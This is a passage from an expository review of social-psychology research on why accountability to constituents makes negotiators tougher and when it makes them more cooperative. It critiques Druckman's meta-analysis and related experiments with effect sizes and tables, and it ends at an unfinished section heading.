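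Changing sixteen variables at once had only a little more than twice the effect of changing one typical variable. The standardised differences were 1.46 (r = 0.59) and 0.65 (r = 0.31). If the effects added up, even six typical variables would have produced a difference of 3.9. The variables must overlap, or some of them do very little in this setting.

Druckman also asked participants to compare the variables in pairs and judge which had made them more or less flexible. They gave little weight to being the primary representative, although they thought being only an adviser had made it easier to compromise. They gave more weight to media coverage, especially in the later stages. These judgments are weaker evidence than the comparison of conditions, because people are not always good judges of what influences them, but they are consistent with the modest effect of representation in the meta-analysis.

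### How far to trust the average

The ranking only partly answers Blake and Mouton. Effect sizes depend on how strongly experimenters manipulated each variable, and some manipulations were much stronger than others. In the strongest experiment on time pressure, negotiators had either 45 or 90 seconds to finish. No experiment varied representation as drastically. Representation might have ranked higher if experimenters had been able to use real constituencies. We can fairly conclude that representation has a weak effect in the laboratory as psychologists have usually set it up, but not that it is a minor influence on negotiators in general.

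The samples are also narrow in other ways. Druckman required only four experiments for a category, and Gelfand and Realo note that researchers had developed and tested their ideas about accountability mainly on Western samples.

Druckman also averaged main effects, meaning the effect of one variable regardless of the others, which can be misleading when variables interact. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes an experiment based on the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but its effect was different when they were accountable to constituents. Separate averages for time pressure and accountability would not show this difference.

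*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a later meta-analysis, pooled results on impasses separately from results on negotiators' strategy. It found that high time pressure increased concessions and made agreement more likely. The effect on strategy was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple. Separate results would be just as useful for representatives, but there seems to be no comparable later meta-analysis of representation or accountability.

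### Groups against individuals

The closest later evidence is about groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons and found that interactions between groups were generally more competitive than interactions between individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect. The effect was larger when group members had to make a single decision together, when the conflict of interest was severe, and when participants could communicate freely. It was smaller when the experimenter had the opponent copy the participants' moves than when the opponent always cooperated.

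Most experimenters have studied this effect with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses whether to cooperate or compete. In the version in Wildschut and Insko's (2025) *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, both sides get 60 if they cooperate and 40 if they compete. If only one competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. The 398 students chose once, without communicating. Those who believed they were voting as members of a group were more competitive than those who believed they were playing alone.

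This supports the idea that people are tougher on behalf of a group, but a member who votes with others is not a representative. Two experiments in Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, are closer to the question. In the first, group leaders accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals. In the second, guilt-prone leaders were less competitive when they were unaccountable, and in that condition they did not differ significantly from individuals.

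In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) varied accountability for both groups and individuals. Students sat in cubicles on two sides of a laboratory, and each talked by video link to the person opposite before making a single choice. Some believed they belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings equally, while others believed they were playing for themselves. Half of the students in each condition expected to meet the two people on their own side afterwards to discuss what they had chosen, and the rest expected to leave separately and stay anonymous.

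| | Expected to discuss their choice | Expected to stay anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who chose to compete | 50% | 26% |
| Individuals who chose to compete | 14% | 17% |

Accountability made group members significantly more competitive, but it made no significant difference to individuals. The individuals also expected to explain themselves to two people, but those people had no stake in the result, so having to face an audience was not enough to make participants tougher. The effect of accountability on group members is 0.22 when converted by the same formula as Druckman's results. This figure assumes 137 pairs, as the paper's degrees of freedom imply; with the 118 pairs (236 participants) that the paper reports, the effect would be 0.24. Both figures are very close to the 1993 average, although participants in this experiment could only cooperate or compete, not concede gradually.

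## Why would answering to constituents make a negotiator tougher?

In the experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, expecting to explain a choice made people more competitive only when their listeners shared the winnings. Psychologists have suggested four reasons why a representative in that position might bargain harder. Representatives may assume their constituents want a win. They may want to look strong to people watching. They may depend on constituents for money, position or trust, and worry about losing them. Or they may feel that anyone who speaks for a group owes it a good result, even if the group will never find out what happened.

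The tenants' representative from the earlier example could easily have all four motives, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies. If she is tough because she has misjudged what her neighbours want, they can simply tell her, but if she is tough because they are in the room, it would help more for them to leave.

### Guessing that constituents want a win

People who must answer to others have a reason to please them but may not know how. Gelfand and Realo follow the psychologist Philip Tetlock in treating accountability as a way of enforcing norms. On this view, representatives look for behaviour that their constituents would accept and that they could defend afterwards. When constituents haven't said what they want, representatives tend to assume that they are expected to compete.

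According to Gelfand and Realo, the representatives in Gruder's *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining* (1971) thought their constituents cared much more about winning than they themselves did. If people are assigned to the two roles at random, representatives and constituents should care equally about winning on average. Representatives who generally think their constituents care more must then be overestimating how much they care, unless being a constituent makes people keener to win.

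This belief may not be the cause of their toughness. People often think of themselves as more reasonable than others, so Gruder's representatives might have said the same about strangers. The belief could also result from the toughness, since someone who has turned down several offers has a motive to say that the constituents expected it. Gruder's negotiators also responded more to the opponent than to accountability. The statistics in Druckman's review give an effect of 0.54 for facing an exploitative opponent rather than a fair one, compared with an average of 0.29 for being accountable.

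Alan Benton and Daniel Druckman ran a better test, because they controlled what representatives knew. Some negotiators bargained only for themselves. Others answered to a group that would divide up whatever they won, and these representatives received instructions to cooperate, instructions to compete, or no instructions. Those without instructions had similarly competitive goals to those instructed to compete, and rejected offers in a similar way. Gelfand and Realo date the experiment to 1973, although Druckman's review lists a comparison of competitive and cooperative constituents, with an effect of 0.26, under a 1974 paper.

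The argument relies on representatives without instructions having looked as tough as those told to compete, but small experiments often miss real differences. Druckman's figure has 75 degrees of freedom. If these came from four conditions of equal size, each had about 20 negotiators, and a comparison of two such groups would detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations less than half the time. The representatives without instructions may therefore have been noticeably softer. They may also have been tough for some other reason, such as a sense of duty, without forming any view of what the group wanted.

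The assumption fits what psychologists have found outside negotiation. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in many kinds of judgement. They concluded that people who know their audience's view before settling on their own tend to shift towards it. People who do not know the audience's view are more likely to think hard, look for flaws in their own reasoning and consider several sides. Those who have already committed themselves often put the extra effort into defending what they have said.

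Tetlock showed the first two reactions in a 1983 experiment in which students gave their thoughts on affirmative action, defence spending and capital punishment. They expected to justify themselves to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. Students who knew the person's politics moved towards that person's views. Those who faced an unknown audience gave more complex answers that weighed competing considerations.

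By this rule, a representative without instructions should become more thoughtful, not tougher. Benton and Druckman's result suggests that such representatives rarely feel unsure what their constituents want. A student who has to discuss capital punishment with a stranger has little basis for guessing the stranger's views, but a representative knows at least that the constituents will receive more if the negotiation goes well. In a distributive task, the representative can sensibly infer that they want a tough negotiator, within limits. That inference is poor in an integrative task, where toughness on every issue can deprive constituents of the gains from trading.

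Lerner and Tetlock's point about commitment may also explain some of the toughness that psychologists have attributed to representing a group. Blake and Mouton's representatives were already committed to their group's solution when they met the other side, so having to answer for the result would have encouraged them to find arguments for that solution, whatever they thought the group wanted.

*Negotiation Behavior by Elected and Appointed Representatives Serving as Group Leaders*, a dissertation from the University of Maryland, also provides some evidence against the guessing explanation. In its experiment, each of 80 participants joined four confederates of the experimenter to discuss a human relations issue and agree on a group position. The participant then learned whether the group was strongly or weakly committed to that position, and negotiated with another confederate. Representatives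 of weakly committed groups were expected to compromise more, but the results on this point were inconclusive. The evidence would be stronger if the groups had told their representatives to cooperate and this had made no difference, because a weakly committed group has not asked its representative to compromise.

### Looking strong to people who are watching

In *Looking Tough* (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton had representatives negotiate on an integrative task, with constituents watching some of the negotiations. Representatives bargained more contentiously when watched and reached lower joint outcomes. In *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's career, Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues write that watched negotiators in this line of research on constituent surveillance used more threats and arguments and tried harder to raise their own status.

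One would expect these tactics from somebody trying to impress an audience, because the audience will recognize a threat as a show of strength, but a good trade can look like backing down.

Constituents who watch a negotiation can also reward or punish their representative for particular moves as well as for the final result. Even a representative who cared only about the reward, and not about looking strong, might therefore become more cautious about conceding in front of them.

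Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer (1981), in *Looking and Competing*, studied the effects of accountability and of whether the two negotiators could see each other. Coders classified the negotiators' verbal and nonverbal messages. Gelfand and Realo report that highly accountable negotiators made more threats, committed themselves to positions more often, argued more and tried harder to dominate. They also achieved lower outcomes. The harm occurred mainly when the negotiators could see each other, and a barrier between them removed much of it.

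Any explanation that looks only at the constituents has trouble explaining that result, because they had the same power over their representatives with or without the barrier. Negotiators who intend to be firm may stare at their opponents, and each may take the other's manner for hostility. Accountability would then start a contest that the negotiators keep going between themselves. Druckman describes the experiment as one about whether teammates or constituents could watch, and so do Putnam and colleagues, which makes it look like stronger evidence for the audience explanation than it is.

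Bert Brown (1970) put participants under more extreme pressure by having them describe embarrassing feelings in front of an audience and lose money if they departed from the instructions. Those who faced an evaluative audience yielded less than those whose audience was not judging them. People evidently care about saving face, but this was very different from bargaining for a constituency, because a person who wants to avoid embarrassment in front of strangers need not feel any pressure to win on their behalf.

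Druckman and Richard Rozelle (1975) made the situation much less embarrassing. They asked people to defend a position they did not hold, either in private or in front of team members who gave feedback on their performance. No money depended on how well they did. The effect was smaller than Brown's, which Druckman attributes to the lower stakes and people's weak commitment to positions they did not hold.

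The table lists the five experiments that Druckman grouped under visibility, from smallest to largest. The correlations come from the statistics in his review, averaged where an experiment had more than one measure.

| Experiment | Conditions compared | df | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 1970 | Evaluative audience, or non-evaluative audience | 40 | 0.39 |
| Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, 1981 | With visual access, or without | 60 | 0.29 |
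| Pruitt and colleagues, 1986 | Constituents watch, or do not | 72 | 0.28 |
| Organ, 1971 | Constituents watch, or do not | 87 | 0.27 |
| Druckman and Rozelle, 1975 | Team members watch and comment, or debate in private | 167–180 | 0.18 |

The effects shrink steadily as the experiments get larger. Druckman may be right that embarrassment and money explain the gap between Brown's result and his own, but chance would explain it just as well. The five results vary less than one would expect even if the true effect were the same in all of them (Q ≈ 2.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.70). Their average, weighted by degrees of freedom, is about 0.25. Being watched thus seems to have a modest effect, about as large as that of being a representative.

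An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the experiment by Pruitt and colleagues (1986), men relied on contentious tactics under surveillance, whereas without surveillance women were more contentious than men. If an audience simply made people want to look strong, it should have done so for both sexes. (Putnam and colleagues credit the finding about men and women to another of Carnevale's 1986 papers, but it comes from the surveillance experiment.)

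More likely, an audience makes people act the way they think it expects someone like them to act. In the early 1980s, American students could easily have thought that constituents wanted a man to be forceful and a woman to be agreeable. Wanting to look strong would then be one result of guessing what constituents want. The experiment does not prove this, since men and women may also have seen the task differently or been treated differently by their opponents.

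Carnevale found something similar when he and Tunguz (2011) studied job interviews. They made some participants accountable for how they conducted the interview and others for its result. Those who had to answer for their conduct expressed more positive emotion and held back negative emotion. Being accountable for both led people to suppress positive emotion. Interviews differ from negotiations, and showing positive emotion is not the same as making a concession, but in this study the emotion people showed when they expected judgement depended on what they had to answer for.

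### Depending on constituents for rewards and trust

Constituents can often pay a representative less, refuse a promotion or send someone else next time. Gelfand and Realo note that representatives are especially motivated to win approval and status when constituents hold this kind of power. A representative might then concede less because it seems the safest way to keep the job, even without believing that toughness is right or that it works.

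Organ (1971) gives a good indication of how much constituents' power might matter. The message negotiators received from their superiors had an effect of 0.66, as described earlier, while whether constituents watched them had an effect of only 0.27. The message explained about six times as much of the variation as the watching did.

The constituents' power can't be credited with all of this, because negotiators also learned from the message what their superiors wanted and, since it was linked to a bargaining strategy, how to carry it out. Someone who didn't fear their superiors might still follow such a message because it settled what to do. To isolate the effect of power, an experimenter would have to send the same message from constituents who could reward the negotiator and from constituents who could not. Organ evidently thought the pressure harmful, since Gelfand and Realo list him among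 researchers who advised representatives to escape evaluation if they could.

Adelberg and Batson (1978) studied resource allocation rather than negotiation, and found that accountable representatives were more likely to choose an allocation rule they thought would please their constituents than one that would help them most. Devotion to the group doesn't easily explain this. It suggests that when constituents' approval and welfare conflict, people who answer to them tend to choose approval. The same could happen in an integrative negotiation, where the trade that helps constituents most may be the one they are least likely to approve of.

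A concession harms a representative more when her constituents don't trust her. If she accepts a rent increase, tenants who trust her may assume that she had to, while tenants who don't may assume that the landlord talked her into it. A distrusted representative therefore has more reason to prove her loyalty by refusing to concede.

James Wall (1975) studied constituents' trust together with the representative's own orientation. The figures in Druckman's review concern only orientation, so they don't show how much trust mattered. They range from 0.28 to 0.51 on four measures of yielding, with just 26 degrees of freedom. *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a later review, lists trust and group status among the influences that more recent researchers have examined.

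The Maryland dissertation has somewhat better evidence about standing. It varied both the group's commitment and whether the representative was elected or appointed. The reasoning was that group members allow a respected leader more room to depart from the group's position, so a representative who feels secure can compromise without looking disloyal. Elected representatives did yield more than appointed ones, and the dissertation attributes this to how they perceived their status.

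But besides raising people's status, winning an election may put them in a good mood or convince them that they have authority to settle. The experiment also measured willingness to compromise after the negotiation, which is not the same as concessions made during it. And leading the group did not have the clear effect that the theory predicted. Half of the participants had led their group while it worked out its arguments, but the results on this point were as inconclusive as those on commitment. Hermann and Kogan had also failed to find that leaders settle faster than delegates. If high standing frees representatives to concede, leaders should concede more readily, but the experiments have seldom found that they do.

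### Owing the group a good result

The remaining explanation is that negotiators are tough because they think their role requires it, even when constituents won't watch them, reward them or receive a report. A lawyer, for example, may fight for a client who will never read the file, because she thinks that is what lawyers do. Michael Enzle and colleagues (1992) called this pressure an implicit role obligation. Blake and Mouton's idea of loyalty is similar, but they also thought representatives feared looking like traitors, which depends on what constituents will hear.

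Most of the standard experiments cannot test whether a sense of duty to the group makes negotiators tougher, because everyone in them is a representative. If they all feel the same duty, it makes them all equally tougher, and comparing them won't reveal its effect. To detect it, an experimenter has to compare people who represent a group but do not answer to it with people who represent nobody.

Druckman's 1967 experiment made nearly that comparison and found almost no effect, but few people feel they owe much to an organization that exists only on paper. The anonymous participants in the experiment by Wildschut and colleagues provide a better test because their groups shared real earnings. Group members competed more often than individuals by 9 percentage points, as we would expect if a sense of duty made people tougher, but each condition had only about 30 pairs, so the difference could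 easily be due to chance. The difference was four times as large among people who expected to discuss their choice.

Pinter and colleagues reasoned that a leader who answers to the group feels pressure to benefit it, while a leader who does not is freer to follow ordinary moral rules about how to treat the other side. The competitive leaders in their first experiment fit this reasoning, but unlike the individuals they were compared with, they had a group and also had to answer to it. The experiment therefore could not show which of the two made them compete.

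The second experiment examined guilt-proneness, the tendency to feel bad about one's own wrongdoing. Guilt-prone leaders became less competitive when nobody could hold them to account. If leaders thought it wrong to let their group down, the guilt-prone ones should have kept competing. They seem to have felt worse about taking advantage of the opponent than about earning less for their group.

This counts against duty as the main cause of toughness, at least among conscientious people in a short laboratory game. It does not rule out duty for people who have a professional code or who have known their constituents for years. Nor does it explain leaders who are not prone to guilt. They may keep competing when nobody holds them to account, but if they share in the group's winnings, they could be competing for personal gain.

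### What separates the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions for two situations that the standard experiments seldom create. In one, constituents do not watch the negotiation and will never learn how it went. In the other, constituents will judge the result but have said beforehand that they want their representative to cooperate.

| Why representatives are tough | Constituents will never find out | Constituents ask for cooperation |
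|---|---|---|
| They assume constituents want a win | Little reason to be tough | Toughness ends |
| They want to look strong | No reason to be tough | Toughness fades, unless conceding still looks weak |
| They depend on rewards and trust | No reason to be tough | Toughness ends if constituents reward cooperation |
| They feel a duty to the group | Toughness continues | Depends on whether the duty is to the group's wishes or its interests |

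Duty is the only explanation that clearly predicts negotiators will be tough without an audience. Results from anonymous group members and unaccountable leaders suggest that this toughness is weak or depends on the person. The three explanations in which constituents' opinion matters therefore account for most of the average effect.

The assumption that constituents want a win most clearly predicts that negotiators will soften when constituents ask for cooperation, because the request corrects that mistaken assumption. A representative acting out of duty might ignore the request. For example, tenants could ask their representative to be friendly to the landlord, and she might still refuse a rent increase because she thinks they will regret the friendliness when the bills arrive. In King and Zeckhauser's terms, she would be a trustee rather than a delegate.

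The limited evidence favours the guess. In Benton and Druckman's research, representatives yielded more when constituents had a cooperative orientation rather than a competitive one. Organ's negotiators also followed the message they received. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's accountable negotiators even conceded more than unaccountable ones when both had a cooperative orientation. An unconditional duty to win or wish to look strong would not produce these results.

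But a representative who depends on constituents would behave the same way. In Benton and Druckman's experiment the group divided the rewards, and in Organ's the constituents held higher positions, so representatives had reason to do what they asked. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having constituents ask for cooperation and then telling some representatives that the constituents would never learn the result. If those representatives became as cooperative as the ones who expected to be judged, knowing what constituents wanted would be enough to change their behavior. If they ignored the request, the toughness in the earlier experiments probably came more from constituents' power than from a mistaken guess about what they wanted.

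## When does accountability make representatives more cooperative?

Accountability can make representatives more cooperative if they have reason to think their constituents will approve of cooperation. The clearest evidence comes from Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment, in which some negotiators expected to work with the other side again. There is weaker evidence that accountability has the same effect on people with collectivist values. Making negotiators answer for how they negotiate, rather than for the result, also seems to help.

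An experiment shows that accountability makes negotiators more cooperative only if accountable negotiators cooperate more than unaccountable ones in the same situation. Some of the best-known experiments on this question compared accountable groups only with each other, and both groups might still have been tougher than negotiators who answered to nobody.

### Expecting to work with the other side again

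In *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984), Ben-Yoav and Pruitt independently varied whether negotiators in an integrative task had to answer to constituents and whether they expected to cooperate with their opponent afterward. When negotiators expected no later cooperation, accountability made them more contentious and lowered joint outcomes, as in earlier experiments. Accountable pairs reached higher joint outcomes than unaccountable pairs when they expected to cooperate later.

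Later researchers sometimes mention only the first half of this result. In *Accountability and Coalitions*, Bouwman, van Deemen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that accountable negotiators compete and earn less. Gelfand and Realo come closer to the full result, citing the experiment for the advice that representatives should build a personal relationship with the other negotiator.

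An average can hide a result like this completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four conditions had these joint outcomes:

| | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| No later cooperation expected | 120 | 100 |
| Later cooperation expected | 120 | 140 |

Accountability lowers the joint outcome by 20 in the first row and raises it by 20 in the second, so its average effect is zero. The interaction, the difference between the two effects, is 40.

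Druckman's meta-analysis, which covers only comparisons of two conditions, reduces Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's result to a single number, −0.46. He attributes it to the representatives' cooperative orientation, which suggests that he compared accountable and unaccountable negotiators only where both expected to cooperate later (the second row). If so, his average includes the half of the experiment in which accountability made people yield more but leaves out the half in which it made them tougher. If he had included both halves and they had cancelled out, as they do in the example, the experiment would have contributed zero and his average for representation would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.24.

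Druckman almost certainly took the number from *A Two-Edged Sword*, because it is about accountability and is the only one of Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's two 1984 papers in his reference list. There is some doubt because he labels the source "1984b" at one point, which could refer to their other paper, on expected cooperation.

Druckman believes that cooperative representatives yielded to reach a settlement, but the negative sign could also mean that they yielded selectively to reach a better one. In the earlier example with two issues, the best agreement required each side to concede completely on the issue it valued less and not at all on the other.

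The second reading is consistent with *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis that tested dual concern theory using 28 studies. The theory explains how people negotiate by how much they care about each side's results. In this theory, people who care only about their own side fight, those who care only about the other side give in, and those who care about both look for a solution that serves both. The meta-analysis found that negotiators who cared about both sides reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, except when they had little resistance to yielding.

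Accountability could supply that resistance. Two friendly negotiators who answer to nobody may split every issue evenly to avoid an argument, and earn 50 each in the earlier example. If both have to justify the result to constituents, they may reject 50 and keep talking until they find the trade that gives each of them 80. If this explanation is right, accountability makes people hold out for more, and the expectation of working together determines whether they threaten each other or look for trades.

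A more recent experiment also suggests that a longer future together makes negotiators more flexible. Druckman, Parlamis and Burns (2022), in *Can loyal party members be flexible negotiators?*, asked people recruited online to negotiate budget allocations as loyal party members in the US Congress. They measured flexibility as the percentage by which people moved on four issues. Without term limits, participants moved further on the other side's preferred issues.

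This result is surprising if the prospect of re-election makes legislators tough, because legislators without term limits have to keep facing the voters. But they also have to keep dealing with the same colleagues, which might matter more. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, since a term limit shortens both relationships. The voters were also imaginary, and nobody had to justify a budget to them.

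### Being told that constituents want cooperation

Constituents can also say they want their representative to cooperate. In Benton and Druckman's comparison (1974), representatives of cooperative constituents yielded about half a standard deviation more than representatives of competitive ones (r = 0.26). Given the sample size, the result is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.04 to 0.46.

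This agrees with Tetlock's view of accountability, since conceding is easier to defend when constituents have asked for cooperation. But both groups in this comparison had constituents, so the result doesn't show that representatives of cooperative constituents conceded more than people who answered to nobody.

By a rough calculation, constituents' request for cooperation may only cancel the toughness that accountability usually produces. In a separate experiment (Benton and Druckman, 1973), negotiators who were accountable to a teammate yielded less than unaccountable ones, by about 0.68 standard deviations (r = 0.32). Representatives without instructions seem to behave much like those told to compete. If so, a representative whose constituents asked for cooperation would be softer than one whose constituents were silent by about 0.54 standard deviations, which would offset most of the 0.68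 increase in toughness. The two figures come from different experiments with different procedures, so the remaining increase could easily be zero or negative.

Gelfand and Realo cite the 1973 paper for the experiment with instructions to cooperate or compete. But that paper's title refers to "salient solutions", meaning obvious compromises, so the 1974 paper, *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations*, is more likely to be the source.

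The first experiment by Druckman and colleagues suggests that a representative's role matters as well. Participants played either loyal or thoughtful party members, whose districts either consistently supported them or were mixed. Loyal members were less flexible, particularly on their own preferred issues. The type of district made no difference. In the second experiment, all participants played loyal members, but some were bipartisan coordinators and others were party whips, whose job is to keep members in line. The coordinators moved further on the other side's preferred issues.

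The participants were probably responding to a description of how someone in their position behaves. The districts might have mattered more if a voter had been waiting to hear the result. Still, the finding on coordinators suggests that an organization can make loyal members more flexible by giving them a job in which cooperation is part of doing well, without having to persuade their constituents first.

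### When cooperation is the norm

If representatives do what they think others will approve of, the effect of accountability should depend on what they have learned to see as acceptable. Gelfand and Realo tested this with collectivism, the degree to which people see themselves as part of a group rather than as separate individuals. They expected collectivists to assume that they should cooperate and individualists to assume that they should compete. Accountability would then make collectivists more cooperative and individualists more competitive.

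Their first study had 102 American students, 66 of European background and 36 of Asian background. They negotiated in pairs of the same sex and ethnic background, with each student representing a partner they had just met. Each pair had 15 minutes to agree on four terms for an advertisement: the discount, the number of colours, the time allowed for payment, and how many people would receive it.

The two sides had directly opposed interests on the discount and the colours. Payment time mattered more to one side and circulation more to the other, so both could gain by trading one for the other. A full trade gave each side 6,200 points. A questionnaire with 16 attitude items measured how collectivist the students were.

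When negotiators were accountable, more collectivist pairs were more willing to concede before the negotiation began, reported more cooperation afterwards, and earned more points. When they were unaccountable, more collectivist pairs scored lower on all three measures. The relationship with collectivism differed significantly between conditions for each measure (p < 0.05), and the difference was nearly significant for how favourably people viewed their opponent.

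As in the invented example, most of this is not visible in the averages. Across all pairs, accountability correlated only weakly with willingness to concede (0.07) and reported cooperation (−0.10). Its correlation with points was stronger (−0.26), with accountable negotiators earning about 195 fewer points each. This difference is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.07), but it suggests that accountability still lowered points for pairs with an average level of collectivism, and that only pairs above the average earned more because of it.

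One reason for caution is the small sample. The researchers analysed pairs rather than individuals, and there were only 51 pairs, 23 accountable and 28 unaccountable. If the interaction truly explained 8 per cent of the variation, an experiment this small would detect it only a little more than half the time. Another reason is that men made up 15 of the 23 accountable pairs but only 12 of the 28 unaccountable ones. This imbalance could be chance, but it matters because men and women reacted differently to constituent surveillance in the experiment by Pruitt and colleagues.

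The evidence on behaviour comes from negotiators' own reports. People who valued cooperation may have described the same conduct as more cooperative, especially if they had a manager to impress. Reported cooperation was also almost unrelated to points earned (r = 0.07). The result for points is therefore more convincing than the result for behaviour, though the differences in points were fairly small. The average negotiator earned 5,814 points, or 94 per cent of the points available from the best trade.

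The experiment also provides no evidence on impasses. The standard deviation of the points was 373, and a single pair scoring zero would have raised it above 800, so either every pair reached agreement or the analysis left out the pairs that didn't.

Among unaccountable pairs, collectivists cooperated less than individualists. This result is harder to explain, because if accountability only makes people follow their norms more closely, collectivists should still cooperate somewhat more when nobody is checking. Perhaps both groups enjoyed being free from what others usually expect of them, but this is a guess, and the experiment did not measure what participants thought their partners wanted.

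Participants also negotiated against fellow students of the same sex and ethnic background. Gelfand and Realo argue that collectivist norms favour cooperation especially with similar people and members of one's own group, so accountability to a group might have made the same participants more competitive towards outsiders.

A second study asked 109 students, 66 in the United States and 43 in Estonia, to imagine a similar negotiation. Accountability and collectivism interacted again. Among students who imagined being accountable, the more collectivist ones expected a more cooperative negotiation, but the study doesn't show whether they would have conceded more. The comparison group imagined having complete authority to decide as well as being unaccountable, and that authority might itself have changed how they saw the negotiation.

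The second study compares people with different values, most of whom were paired with a compatriot who had similar values. It is not evidence of a difference between countries. Gelfand and Realo chose Estonia because earlier research had found its people more collectivist, but the Estonian and American students did not differ significantly in collectivism (p > 0.30). Researchers can't assign values at random, so something else correlated with collectivism could also explain the results.

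### Answering for the process instead of the result

Constituents who want cooperation will not get it if they judge their representatives only by individual results. Bouwman and colleagues provide a good example. In their experiment, 87 students negotiated in groups of three over how to divide points. They could earn points only by forming a coalition:

| Coalition | Points to divide |
|---|---|
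| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 70 |
| A, B and C | 80 |

The group earns the most if all three players join, but however they divide the 80 points, some pair could do better by leaving out the third. To prevent this, A and B would need at least 60 between them, A and C at least 40, and B and C at least 70. These amounts add up to 170 and count each player twice, so the three would need at least 85 points. If they split the 80 evenly, for example, each gets about 27, but A and B could get 30 each by leaving out C.

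Nine groups played without accountability. In the other ten, each player had a personal viewer who watched the negotiation and received a bonus worth 30 per cent of the player's points. After two minutes, play stopped for the viewers to comment, then continued for three minutes. Finally, each viewer gave their player a green card or a red card, which deducted two points. Every group played six rounds.

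Unaccountable players formed a coalition of all three in 48 of 54 rounds, compared with 22 of 60 for accountable players. Unaccountable groups earned an average of 464 points out of a possible 480, and accountable groups earned 375, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Chocolates promised to the highest-scoring student gave players in both conditions a reason to compete, but the unaccountable players still usually shared.

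Bouwman and colleagues also conclude that accountability made failure to agree more likely, as they had predicted, but this conclusion is less secure. Four of the 60 accountable rounds ended without a coalition, compared with none of the 54 unaccountable rounds, and an exact test of this difference alone gives p = 0.12. Even that result overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that six rounds played by overlapping sets of people are independent.

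It is also unclear which part of the treatment caused the harm. The viewers watched, advised and evaluated the players and had a stake in the points, so the experiment combines surveillance and accountability. Each viewer earned more if their own player was in a profitable pair, and lost out if the other two players formed one. Even if all three viewers had said exactly what they wanted, they could still have pushed their players towards leaving somebody out, so the players don't seem to have simply misjudged their viewers' wishes.

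The researchers suggest, but did not test, that accountability may need to focus more on process if it is meant to improve performance. For example, a viewer could judge whether the player tried to include everyone, rather than how many points they brought back.

*Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, 2000) did test process accountability, though in negotiations between two sides. It focused on the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. In the earlier example, the buyer values issue A at 80 and issue B at 20, while the seller values B at 80 and would gladly give up A for it. A buyer who assumed that the seller had the same priorities as the buyer would see no point in offering this trade, because the seller would seem to be giving up 80 for 20.

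In two experiments, some negotiators had to answer for how they negotiated and others did not. In the first, accountable negotiators became less likely to assume a fixed pie during face-to-face talks and reached more integrative agreements. The second supported these findings. The explanation is that people who must defend how they negotiated have a reason to be accurate, so they pay more attention to what the other side says about its priorities.

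This is an important exception to the usual effect, because the accountable negotiators did better than unaccountable ones in the same task. It is less clear that their motives were more cooperative. Even a representative who cares only about the constituents should want to know what the other side values, to work out what to ask for in return. Hawkish constituents may therefore accept process accountability more readily than a request that their representative be friendly.

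But these experiments compared process accountability with no accountability, not with accountability for the result. They do not show how much constituents would gain by replacing accountability for the result with process accountability, or what would happen if they used both. Many constituents would surely still care about the result, and a representative who must show both a careful process and a high price may concentrate on the price.

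Process accountability also takes time to work. De Dreu's later article, *A PACT Against Conflict Escalation in Negotiation and Dispute Resolution*, lists a balance of power, process accountability, cooperative motivation and time as four things that may reduce or reverse escalation. Negotiators with only five minutes can't learn much about each other's priorities, even if someone will later examine carefully what they did.

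In Mosterd and Rutte's negotiation experiment (2000), time pressure did not make accountable representatives more cooperative in the way it did people who negotiated for themselves. One possible reason is that people in a hurry fall back on simple assumptions, and a representative's simplest assumption is that the constituents want a win. A deadline that helps two owners reach agreement could therefore help their agents much less. Bouwman and colleagues cite the experiment in support of their predictions that accountable negotiators compete more and fail to reach a deal more often.

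### Sharing responsibility, or owing it to the opponent

Another way to reduce the pressure on representatives is to send several of them. O'Connor found that accountability made people who negotiated alone more competitive, but members of a team divided the pressure between them, so each felt little responsibility for the outcome. Bouwman and colleagues cite her as finding that accountable teams were more competitive, but she found this in people who negotiated alone.

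If teams are less affected by accountability only because nobody feels responsible, their members have no new reason to cooperate with the other side. They may also put less effort into finding a good agreement, which their constituents may not like. O'Connor's result is therefore evidence that teams weaken the effect of accountability, not that they reverse it.

The relationship between teammates also matters. In *Negotiation teamwork*, teams of friends negotiated against teams of strangers. The strangers took a larger share of the joint profit when teammates were accountable to a supervisor than when they negotiated for themselves. Friends may have cared more about getting on with each other, or strangers may have cared more about the supervisor. Because a share is relative, this result doesn't show whether accountability made the strangers tougher or the friends softer, or whether the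 total profit changed.

Negotiators can also be accountable to each other. Kramer, Pommerenke and Newton (1993) found that negotiators cared more about equal outcomes when they were highly accountable to each other, according to Bouwman and colleagues. This fits the idea that people try to satisfy whoever will judge them, since an opponent is unlikely to approve of a one-sided deal. But this accountability was to the other side, and a representative who also answers to constituents may find that the two want opposite things. An equal division can also leave both sides worse off than they could be. In the two-issue example, the sides could get 50 each when a trade would give them 80 each.

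### Which conditions reverse the effect?

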